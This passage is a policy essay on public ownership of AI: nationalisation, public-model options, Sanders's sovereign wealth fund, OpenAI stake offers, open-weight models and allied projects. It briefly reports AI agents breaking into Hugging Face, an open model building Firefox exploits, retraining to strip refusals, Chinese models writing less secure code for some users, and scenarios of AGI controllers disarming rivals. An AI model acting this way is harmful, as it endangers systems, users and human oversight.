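Supporters of public ownership think the public is entitled to a share of the profits from AI, because it supplied much of what AI companies use and will suffer if the technology goes wrong. Neither Aschenbrenner's project nor Chessen and Martell's programme would give taxpayers such a share. Some supporters want the state to take over the companies, while others want it to build its own model or to own shares in companies that otherwise stay private.

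### Why the public might have a claim

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, images and code. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, points out that writers, artists, scientists and ordinary internet users made this material over generations, and that companies mostly took it without asking or paying. He quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI trained its models on the "learnings of humanity". Sanders concludes that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more bluntly that the public should own AI because the public built it.

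Public money also paid for much of the early research. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation funded AI for decades before anyone made much money from it, and Canadian grants helped keep neural network research going when it was unfashionable.

The argument is also about risk. AI executives themselves predict that their products will destroy a great many jobs. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if they are right, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to them.

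The argument from data doesn't show why the state should own shares or why only Americans should benefit. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that "influence does not create ownership", since everyone who makes anything draws on earlier work. Copying a book without permission is a more specific wrong, but it wrongs the author, so it supports paying authors rather than giving shares to the state. The data also came from all over the world. Sanders writes that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but his bill would pay all Americans equally, including those who have never published anything, and would pay nothing to a Nigerian novelist whose books are in the training data.

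The argument from risk is better, though it mainly supports giving the public a say, which regulation can also do. Supporters of public ownership therefore have to show that it achieves something taxes and regulation don't. They can plausibly argue that shares give the public part of a company's expected future profits even while it is losing money and so paying no tax on profits. They can also plausibly argue that a shareholder with enough votes can stop a decision inside the company before it does harm.

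### Income rights and control rights

Those two answers rely on different rights. A right to income entitles a shareholder to part of what the company pays out and to the money from selling the shares. A right to control lets the shareholder vote on directors and major decisions. Ordinary shares usually carry both, but a contract or a law can separate them.

The US government already holds examples of each. It obtained 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its stake mainly gives it a right to income. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions but gives it no profits. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of Volkswagen's capital but has 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions.

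### Full nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to hold both rights in full. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be allowed to keep. Aschenbrenner also starts from the idea that AI is a weapon, but he wants the companies as partners, while Ackerman wants their owners removed. Some readers took Ackerman's column as a call for a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, because the dispute is about sovereignty and "the people must win".

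Ackerman argues that the companies can't be trusted, and cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission for anything smaller. That seems unfair, since laws often reserve their strongest powers for the worst cases and leave the rest to fines and lawsuits. But he reasonably objects to a company helping to write the rule for when the state may stop it.

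Ackerman would rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is also the basis for the DX priority ratings in the congressional commission's proposal. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in the Forever Wars newsletter in November 2025, he concedes that the Act may not permit outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let the power to requisition property lapse the following year. Ackerman would therefore wait for a crash. When the companies asked for a rescue, the government could impose contract terms close to confiscation or put them into receivership. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also connect nationalisation with the companies' failure. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026),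 they hope that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profit.

The public's gain would depend on the price the government paid. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about $4,100 for each of 340 million US residents. The public would get control but would make money only if OpenAI's value rose further. Taking the company without compensation would transfer far more wealth to the public, but the government would probably lose in court. After a crash, the government would pay much less, but for a business in which investors had just lost confidence.

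Ackerman's route also raises a problem of democratic control. The Defense Production Act lets a president act largely on his own finding that something is essential to national defence, and Ackerman openly wants to use "the sprawling growth of presidential authority" against the companies. Although he can fairly answer that the companies' owners are also unelected, a seizure by presidential order would bypass the legislature, and every later president would inherit the models.

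Some socialists doubt that public ownership would help. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of class war, designed to cheapen labour, and argues that nationalising it would not change that. A state could choose kinder uses than a private owner would, but it is also a very large employer with an incentive to cut its wage bill.

### A public option

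A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, such as a public library in a city that also has bookshops. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, applied the idea to AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the government to build and run its own AI systems so that it doesn't depend on a few companies for technology it needs for defence. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI shows how such dependence can cause trouble for both sides.

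Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues against leaving AI solely to a few American companies, citing ethical lapses at Google, Facebook and Elon Musk's Twitter. In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to keep public institutions free from Big Tech's influence, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Il Foglio objects that the party has merged two questions, since Italy could keep its data under Italian control and check how the systems work by using private Italian or European suppliers.

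In September 2025, two public Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code and the means of reconstructing the training data, which very few private developers do. The data covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The developers also removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including material collected before the owners opted out. Apertus addresses part of Sanders's complaint about data without giving anyone a share in a company.

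It doesn't match the best private models, though. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the same number as Meta's largest Llama 2 model from 2023. A public model as good as the best private ones would cost far more, perhaps as much as Chessen and Martell's programme would spend in a year.

A public option gives citizens control over one model, through whatever body runs it, and usually cheap or free access to it. A good enough public model could also hold down private prices, because customers could switch to it. But citizens would get no income from private companies and no control over them. Those companies could still build whatever they liked, so a public option would do little about the danger that worries Ackerman.

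### A public stake

In remarks reported in March 2026, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

OpenAI's formal proposals would leave the company in private hands. Its *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes, among other policies, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". According to The Decoder, the fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. The paper sets no percentage and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first money would come from.

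*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, as long as other leading developers gave up the same share. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Babel's *OpenAI планує передати уряду США 5% стартапу* ("OpenAI plans to give the US government 5% of the start-up"), citing the same report, compares the proposed fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from invested oil money. The talks were at an early, "conceptual" stage, and a deal might need congressional approval.

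The summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, describes a one-time 50% tax on the equity of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The companies would pay in voting shares. Those with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in direct payments to Americans.

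A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, notes that the commission would vote all the fund's shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

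Even the 50% stake needs careful drafting. If a company issued new shares equal to half of its existing ones, the public would own a third of the enlarged company. To give the public half, the company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had.

The bill faces legal and political obstacles. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, argues that it would violate the Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation. The drafters call the levy an excise tax, presumably to bring it under Congress's broad power to tax, but courts may not accept the label. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won the midterms, but a filibuster or veto could still stop the bill.

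In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) are less concerned with money than with whether the public will have any real influence over how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They note that the Trump administration has announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies, with little or no public discussion. The Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid, but they argue that a profitable deal struck by officials in private still fails to serve much of the purpose of public ownership.

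| Proposal | Share of the companies | Right to income | Right to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's nationalisation | 100% | All profits and losses go to the state | Complete |
| Public option, such as Apertus | None | None | Over the public model only |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Yearly payout of 5% of the fund's value | Half the votes and board seats |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not set | Returns could go to citizens | None proposed |
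| Altman's reported offer | 5% of each leading developer | Probably a dividend | Little, even if the shares carry votes |

### What a stake would pay

At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion, or about $206 for each of 340 million residents. But a fund could give away its shares only once. If it instead paid out 4% of its value annually, each resident would get about $8 a year.

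Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that half of all the companies the bill covers would be worth $7 trillion. This allows a comparison of small and large stakes, in one company or in the whole industry:

| Stake | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $70 billion | $206 | $8 |
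| 50% of OpenAI | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of all covered companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

Sanders's own figure of more than $1,000 a person assumes a 5% payout.

An extra $8 a year would make little difference to a household, while $1,000 a person would be noticeable but far too little to replace a lost wage. To pay every resident $1,000 a year at 4%, a fund would need $8.5 trillion. If it held only 5% of OpenAI, the company would have to be worth $170 trillion, about 120 times its September valuation and considerably more than the world produces in a year. If the fund held 5% of every covered company, the industry would have to grow about twelvefold, which would take around 14 years at 20% a year, ignoring inflation. Sanders's fund would need to grow by only about a fifth. A 5% stake would therefore pay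 a meaningful dividend only if AI transforms the economy, though its supporters might say that is exactly when people would need the money.

The bill promises the public both income and control, but for a while even a large fund might have to give up some control to provide the income. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading laboratories were losing money, apart from Anthropic, which was heading for its first profitable quarter. It calls a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits Sanders's plan badly, because the government would pay nothing for its shares. But companies without profits rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell about 5% of its shares every year to make its payout. After ten years, a 50% stake would have shrunk to about 30%, and the public would have lost its power to block decisions.

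### Political control and weaker innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects every version of state ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks officials with shares in AI companies would start choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. Officials could also influence what models are allowed to output. He cites the administration's use of its golden share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

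The steel plant is good evidence for Thierer's point, because it shows how soon a government will use a control right for political ends. He also criticises Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, for threatening broadcasters' licences over coverage Carr disliked, but this example is weaker because the government did not own any of the broadcasters. Supporters of ownership can reply that governments can already pressure companies, and that a commission with members from both parties would at least do so openly. The commission's independence is uncertain, since the bill's summary includes strict conflict-of-interest rules but no protection against dismissal by the president.

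Thierer's economic objection is that markets discover what works by letting many firms try and fail, and officials can't replace that process. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the size of the state's stake. If an investor puts $100 into a start-up that has a one-in-five chance of making the investment worth $1,000, the expected payoff is $200. If the state takes half the shares of every company that succeeds, the expected payoff falls to $100, and the investor might as well keep the money. With a 5% stake it falls only to $190, which would change few decisions.

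R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds that the tax would fall on gross receipts and leave companies with less to reinvest. This misreads the bill, which uses receipts only to decide which companies must pay. They would pay in shares and keep their cash, although raising more would probably be harder.

Sanders doesn't really deny that his plan could slow AI down. He says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". That makes sense for someone who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast, but it conflicts with his promise that the dividend will grow with the companies. If the commission used its votes to delay a risky model, the delay could reduce the payments that made the fund popular.

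Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His case is strong if the only goal is government revenue. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has a bigger claim on a profitable company's earnings than a 5% shareholder does. A stake is worth more than the tax while a company is valuable but unprofitable, as OpenAI is now.

### A shareholder that also regulates

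A government that owns part of an AI company would lose money by regulating it strictly. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without clear barriers between the roles. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, a fund that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose $7 billion, or about $21 a resident. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 a resident, which voters would notice. Depending on the income could also make the government less accountable to its citizens.

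Kalash proposes a passive stake, held by a separate public fund whose votes would be capped or suspended. The companies would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or insolvency. This would reduce the conflict considerably, but it would also give up the control that Sanders, Wilkins and Tucker want. Sanders's supporters can reply that public safety is one of the commission's legal duties, and that private shareholders have even stronger reasons to resist a costly safety rule. However, the government would also be writing the safety rules, which private shareholders don't do.

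The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, worries that state support will entrench the companies already ahead. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through federal investments, tax credits for data centres and help with foreign sales. Two of the institute's directors, Kak and Myers West, and the historian Susannah Glickman argue from history that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country competitive or create lasting jobs, although it can make some people very rich.

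Their warning applies most directly to Altman's offer. A fund that held 5% of today's leading AI companies would lose money whenever a newcomer or a free open-weight model took their customers, so the government would have a reason to protect those companies. The companies may well want that protection. Il Foglio reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software contractor Palantir, claims OpenAI and Anthropic are courting the state to escape legal liabilities and shore up their finances. Palantir depends heavily on government contracts, so Karp is not a neutral observer.

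Sanders's bill handles this better, because any company that reached $200 million in AI sales would have to hand over shares. The fund would then own part of the newcomer too, so it would have less reason to protect the old leaders from competition. The fund would still lose money if customers switched to a model anyone could download for free.

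## The case for competing developers and open models

Free AI models would lower the value of a public fund's shares but benefit customers. Some people think cheap AI from many developers would do more for the public than a dividend or a national project.

Advocates of competing developers and open models usually make two arguments, which they often run together. The first is that companies that fear losing customers sell better systems to more people, sooner, without needing anyone's permission. The second is that once a developer has published a model's weights, no company or government can take them back. Competition and open weights can exist separately. Three companies that keep their weights secret can compete fiercely, and a state with a monopoly could publish every model it makes.

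### What competition does for access

A company with the only good model can charge high prices and take its time over improvements until it has a close rival. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that many businesses saw their AI bills multiply over the past year and turned to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI and other US companies have since cut the prices of some of their best models, without any regulator ordering them to.

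Even the prospect of a national project could weaken this competition. *AI wars*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, says companies might lose their bet on superintelligence either way. If they fail, they will have wasted vast sums, and if they succeed, Washington may insist on keeping the results for itself. Investors who expect that will put in less money now. The slowdown would hurt anyone waiting for better and cheaper products, though some people would welcome it.

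Competition widens access only while the companies are free to sell. On 12 June 2026, US export controls led to a brief worldwide suspension of access to two Anthropic models, according to *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion piece in Türkiye's Daily Sabah. Customers could turn to another American company, but the same government could restrict that company too, so having several American suppliers may seem to people in Türkiye much like having one.

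### What open weights add

A hospital that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected that day, and it would have kept its patients' records in the building instead of sending them to a provider. Daily Sabah argues on these grounds that institutions should move sensitive work to open-weight models.

Open weights also let customers keep money that would otherwise go to a model's owner. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, so competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If the computing for a job costs $1 and the owner of a closed model charges $5, the owner keeps $4. If several hosts sell an equally good open model, most of that $4 stays with the customer.

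But the owner would have used some of the $4 to train the next model. A developer that gives its weights away needs another source of money, or another motive. Nvidia, one of the biggest backers of open-weight companies, sells the chips that run the models. Chinese developers get state subsidies, according to the Manhattan Institute. Without sponsors, open models would probably be smaller than closed ones and released later. This helps explain why advocates of openness often ask for public money.

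Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a detailed American case for such support in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* in August 2025. It launched his ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. At the time, Lambert worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that could expect to benefit from more funding.

Lambert's argument is mainly about research. Closed laboratories spend most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results. Google invented the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and shared it, so everyone could build on it. Researchers now need open models to do comparable work. When Lambert wrote, they were using Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for much of their research on a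 promising new training method.

Lambert wants the United States to have at least one laboratory, and preferably several, training open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. He opposes splitting the money among many small projects because they would not produce a leading model. His yardstick is the Nvidia H100, which costs roughly $30,000, so 10,000 would cost about $300 million. That is 0.3% of the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell would spend on an Apollo-style programme, though buildings, power and staff would add to the cost.

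The Trump administration accepted part of this argument. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls open models essential for academic research and says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It also proposes making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing time. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that this includes expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time. But the plan lets each developer decide whether to release its models, so the government can encourage open models but can't ensure that any are released.

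Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the move towards open models a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers like the United Kingdom. These countries could adapt an American model without depending on an American company to keep it running.

### What a free model leaves out

Weights, training data, code and compute are separate goods, and a developer can share some of them while keeping the others.

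| What people get | What they can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | Use it on the owner's terms | The owner's continued permission |
| The weights | Run the model and adapt it | Chips, and people who can operate them |
| The weights, training data and code | Also study what the model learned from, and build a similar one | Many more chips, if they want to build one |

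The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open-weight developers usually publish only a model's weights, while fully open-source developers also publish the training data and code. The difference matters most to researchers, because a scientist who wants to know why a model gives biased answers has to see its training data, while a hospital may only care whether the model works.

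Anyone can download an open model, but they still need chips to run it. The chips must hold the model's weights in memory for it to run at a useful speed. Lambert put the leading open models of 2025 at 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. At one byte each, 600 billion parameters fill 600 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight 80-gigabyte chips, which would cost about $240,000 at $30,000 each. A small firm can rent the chips instead. It would still depend on a host, but it could change hosts and keep the same model. An organisation that buys its own chips also needs staff to keep the system secure and up to date.

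Smaller models reduce this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). A school or workshop with a good gaming computer can therefore use something close to last year's best AI. This is a large benefit in rich countries, but a smaller one where such a computer costs several months' wages.

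### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months.

The four-month lag is a rough average. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.0, and the margins of error are several points wide. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some hosts may run open models in a degraded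 form, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The real lag could well be closer to eight months than four.

The longer free models take to catch up, the longer the leading developer can charge extra for being ahead. If they catch up in four months, users soon get most of the value, but if they take three years, the developer can collect high profits throughout, and people who can't afford its prices go without. However, if Aschenbrenner is right about military leads, a four-month lead in weapons may be dangerous even though it is short enough to spread the economic gains.

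A closed national project would probably lengthen the time open developers take to catch up with the leaders. They catch up partly by learning from those leaders. They read published research, hire people who have worked at leading companies, and sometimes use *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that a White House official accused China in April of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale", partly by this method. A secure project that published nothing, sold nothing and watched its staff closely would block all three routes. It might also buy up chips that open developers need.

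Aschenbrenner's plan would deliberately widen the gap by keeping open models a couple of years behind the best. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch's index. With a two-year lag, the best open model that month would have been about as capable as the best model of April 2024. Even the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129.4, 29 points below GPT-5.5, so the gap would have been more than three times the one Epoch measured.

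### Hostile states and criminals

Anyone can download an open model, including a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues against the call to "just open-source everything". He says that if American companies published superintelligence, the Chinese government would get it free, build more data centres than the United States, and use it with less caution. He compares full openness to having no government, which he thinks is more likely to end in tyranny than freedom.

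In the same footnote, he predicts that openness will matter less as AGI approaches. He expects only two or three leading developers to remain, because training will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the best methods will be secret. The evidence so far is against him. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are very rough for closed models, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points lower than GPT-5, although it came out nearly six months later.

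His security objection has become stronger, though. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A company that sells access to a closed model can detect this kind of work and close the account, but the developer of an open model can't cut off someone who runs the weights on a private server. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

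The usual reply is that defenders need open models too. After agents from OpenAI, a closed laboratory, broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders found that the safety filters on closed models couldn't distinguish them from attackers. Daily Sabah, citing Nvidia, reports that Hugging Face ran an earlier open-weight GLM model on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and stopped the attack.

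The Cato Institute goes further and claims that the greater danger right now is a government that restricts how the industry develops, and that open models help to prevent top-down control. The Firefox attacks make the first claim hard to accept for cyber security. Still, software makers can often fix a vulnerability within days. The argument from defence is much weaker for biology, because nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that fast.

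Waiting before publishing a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain along these lines. The leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked each one for risk. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to attract users and safe enough to publish.

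The range looks even narrower beside Aschenbrenner's lag of a couple of years. People can already download Chinese models that are well under a year behind the best closed ones, so few would choose an American model from two years ago. A long lag would therefore hold back the technology only if China's developers kept to it too.

US policy has so far been more relaxed about open models than closed ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the administration's voluntary reviews of advanced AI would leave open models out. Open models are usually less dangerous as long as they lag behind closed ones. But developers can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be harmful, as they could a closed one, so there is a good case for reviewing powerful open models most carefully of all.

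### The lead has moved to China

Most of the open models that people now download come from China. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, about 70% of new adapted versions started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023.

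Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models, and models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. A company can also download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. But Lambert and Brand found the same shift in data on how much text each model processes through OpenRouter, a popular service that offers access to many models. American models can still find users. OpenAI's largest open model, GPT-OSS 120B, has had far more downloads than is typical for its size.

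Some American companies use Chinese models. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose such use on their websites. Officials fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese AI. The Manhattan Institute cites tests that found more immediate security problems: Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

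The dependence is milder than it would be with a closed service, because Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on someone else's servers. But it can withhold the next model or publish it late, and Beijing could order it to do either. The short gap that American users enjoy therefore depends largely on future decisions by companies that answer to another government. This is the strongest reason for an American supporter of open models to want American ones, even if the Chinese models are cheap and good.

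### When competition ends in monopoly

Competition might also end by itself. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), an Oxford discussion paper, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores how this could happen. He calls his scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome that would be disastrous. It begins with AI that does what people do across a wide range of mental work.

In Carvalho's scenario, the best AI continues to need huge investment and private know-how, so only a few companies can build it. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give these companies a separate, looser set of rules. With that advantage, the companies buy up other businesses, such as those in energy and logistics, until they own much of the world economy. Because their technology matters for defence, they become partners of the state and then part of its security apparatus. They can then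 punish a disfavoured firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. In the paper's abstract, Carvalho calls competition policy "a critical tool" for avoiding this.

He adds that market power becomes political power in this way only if the leaders have a *moat*, an advantage that rivals cannot easily overcome. Open models that catch up in four to eight months are evidence that this advantage is currently small. They also serve some of the purpose of competition policy by giving customers an alternative. Regulators could protect that alternative by blocking mergers or stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models.

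Aschenbrenner's project would merge the leading American laboratories, ending the competition between them. So far prices are falling and newcomers keep arriving, so a merger now would create a monopoly. If private competition were heading for a monopoly anyway, he could argue that a public one would at least have an elected government in charge. Rival developers may also check one another's abuses of power, and a merger would remove that check.

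### Public money for open models

A government can have both a large public programme and open models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says it is contributing $75 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, and that Nvidia is adding $77 million. Ai2 leads the project, which will publish a fully open set of models for American scientists. Its computing systems began to come online in May 2026. That month, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argued that researchers without weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box".

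The arrangement resembles Switzerland's Apertus, except that an independent nonprofit does the work and a chip company pays half. The project's whole budget is $152 million, less than two hours' worth of the roughly $725 billion that four technology giants plan to invest in 2026. It shows that a publicly funded project can be fully open, but not that such a project can produce a frontier model.

The project lacks money, and it has also lost its leader. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the project and Ai2's main language model, has joined Microsoft's superintelligence team with two leading colleagues. Ai2's main backer, a foundation with $3.1 billion, now prefers practical applications to expensive work on new models. A federal grant evidently wasn't enough to keep the team together. Ai2 has continued its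 work, and at the end of November it began a week of fully open releases, including tools for training models and AI agents for scientific research.

The Genesis Mission also includes an open-weight model for scientific computing, Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy and the start-up Arcee AI announced in July 2026. According to Arcee AI (2026), the company will find the compute, train the model and release it, while scientists at the national laboratories will supply data, set research tasks and test the results. The department reviews all its material before handing it over, so it can keep sensitive data out of a model that anyone may download. People will also have to approve the system's decisions on matters such as safety and publication. The model was only a plan when it was announced, but it gives a state programme a way to publish weights while withholding sensitive data.

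Open models and a national project conflict when the state wants to be the only one with a particular ability. The Hindustan Times column predicts that governments will regulate or take over the most capable systems while lesser models transform the everyday economy. Aschenbrenner would accept that arrangement, and so might many supporters of open models, if the lesser models were only a few months behind.

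They would still compete for researchers and chips, and the DX rating in the congressional commission's proposal would put the national project first in line for the chips. Unless Congress reserved some compute for open developers, a project like Ai2's would have to wait for whatever was left.

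## The case for a project shared among democracies

About 96% of people live outside the United States, and they would have no vote on a US AGI project, even if Americans had full democratic control over it. An American researcher who lost chips to the project could complain to a member of Congress, but a researcher in Lagos or Mumbai could not.

Governments often make decisions that affect foreigners. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, Nigeria has to pay more on its debts, but few people think Nigerians should vote on US monetary policy. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain why AGI might be different in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Whoever controls the first AGI will decide what values and instructions it follows. If it soon leads to superintelligence, the people in control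 could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other army and stop anyone else from catching up. They would in effect govern the world, though most of the people in it would never have voted for them.

MacAskill and Hadshar think the evidence can't yet rule this out. If progress is slower, or rivals stay only a few months behind, a US project would be more like the Federal Reserve, with a lot of influence abroad but not unlimited power.

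### Aschenbrenner's two offers

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make one offer to its allies and another to everyone else. The first would resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because they help make chips, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry. The allies would presumably have to consent to military use, but he doesn't mention giving them votes on anything else or a share of the profits.

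The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Most members of Congress didn't know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to withhold consent. It tested its own bomb in 1952, but if a lead of a few months can decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, a betrayed ally would not have six years to catch up.

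The second offer would resemble Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on AI with military uses. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to enforce those countries' commitments if necessary, but he does not name anyone who could hold the United States to its own.

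No such coalition had appeared by 21 May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his forecasts.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get some of the technology and contracts, while the United States leads. He lists seven properties that a project to build advanced AI should have, and ranks three kinds of project on each, from 1 (best).

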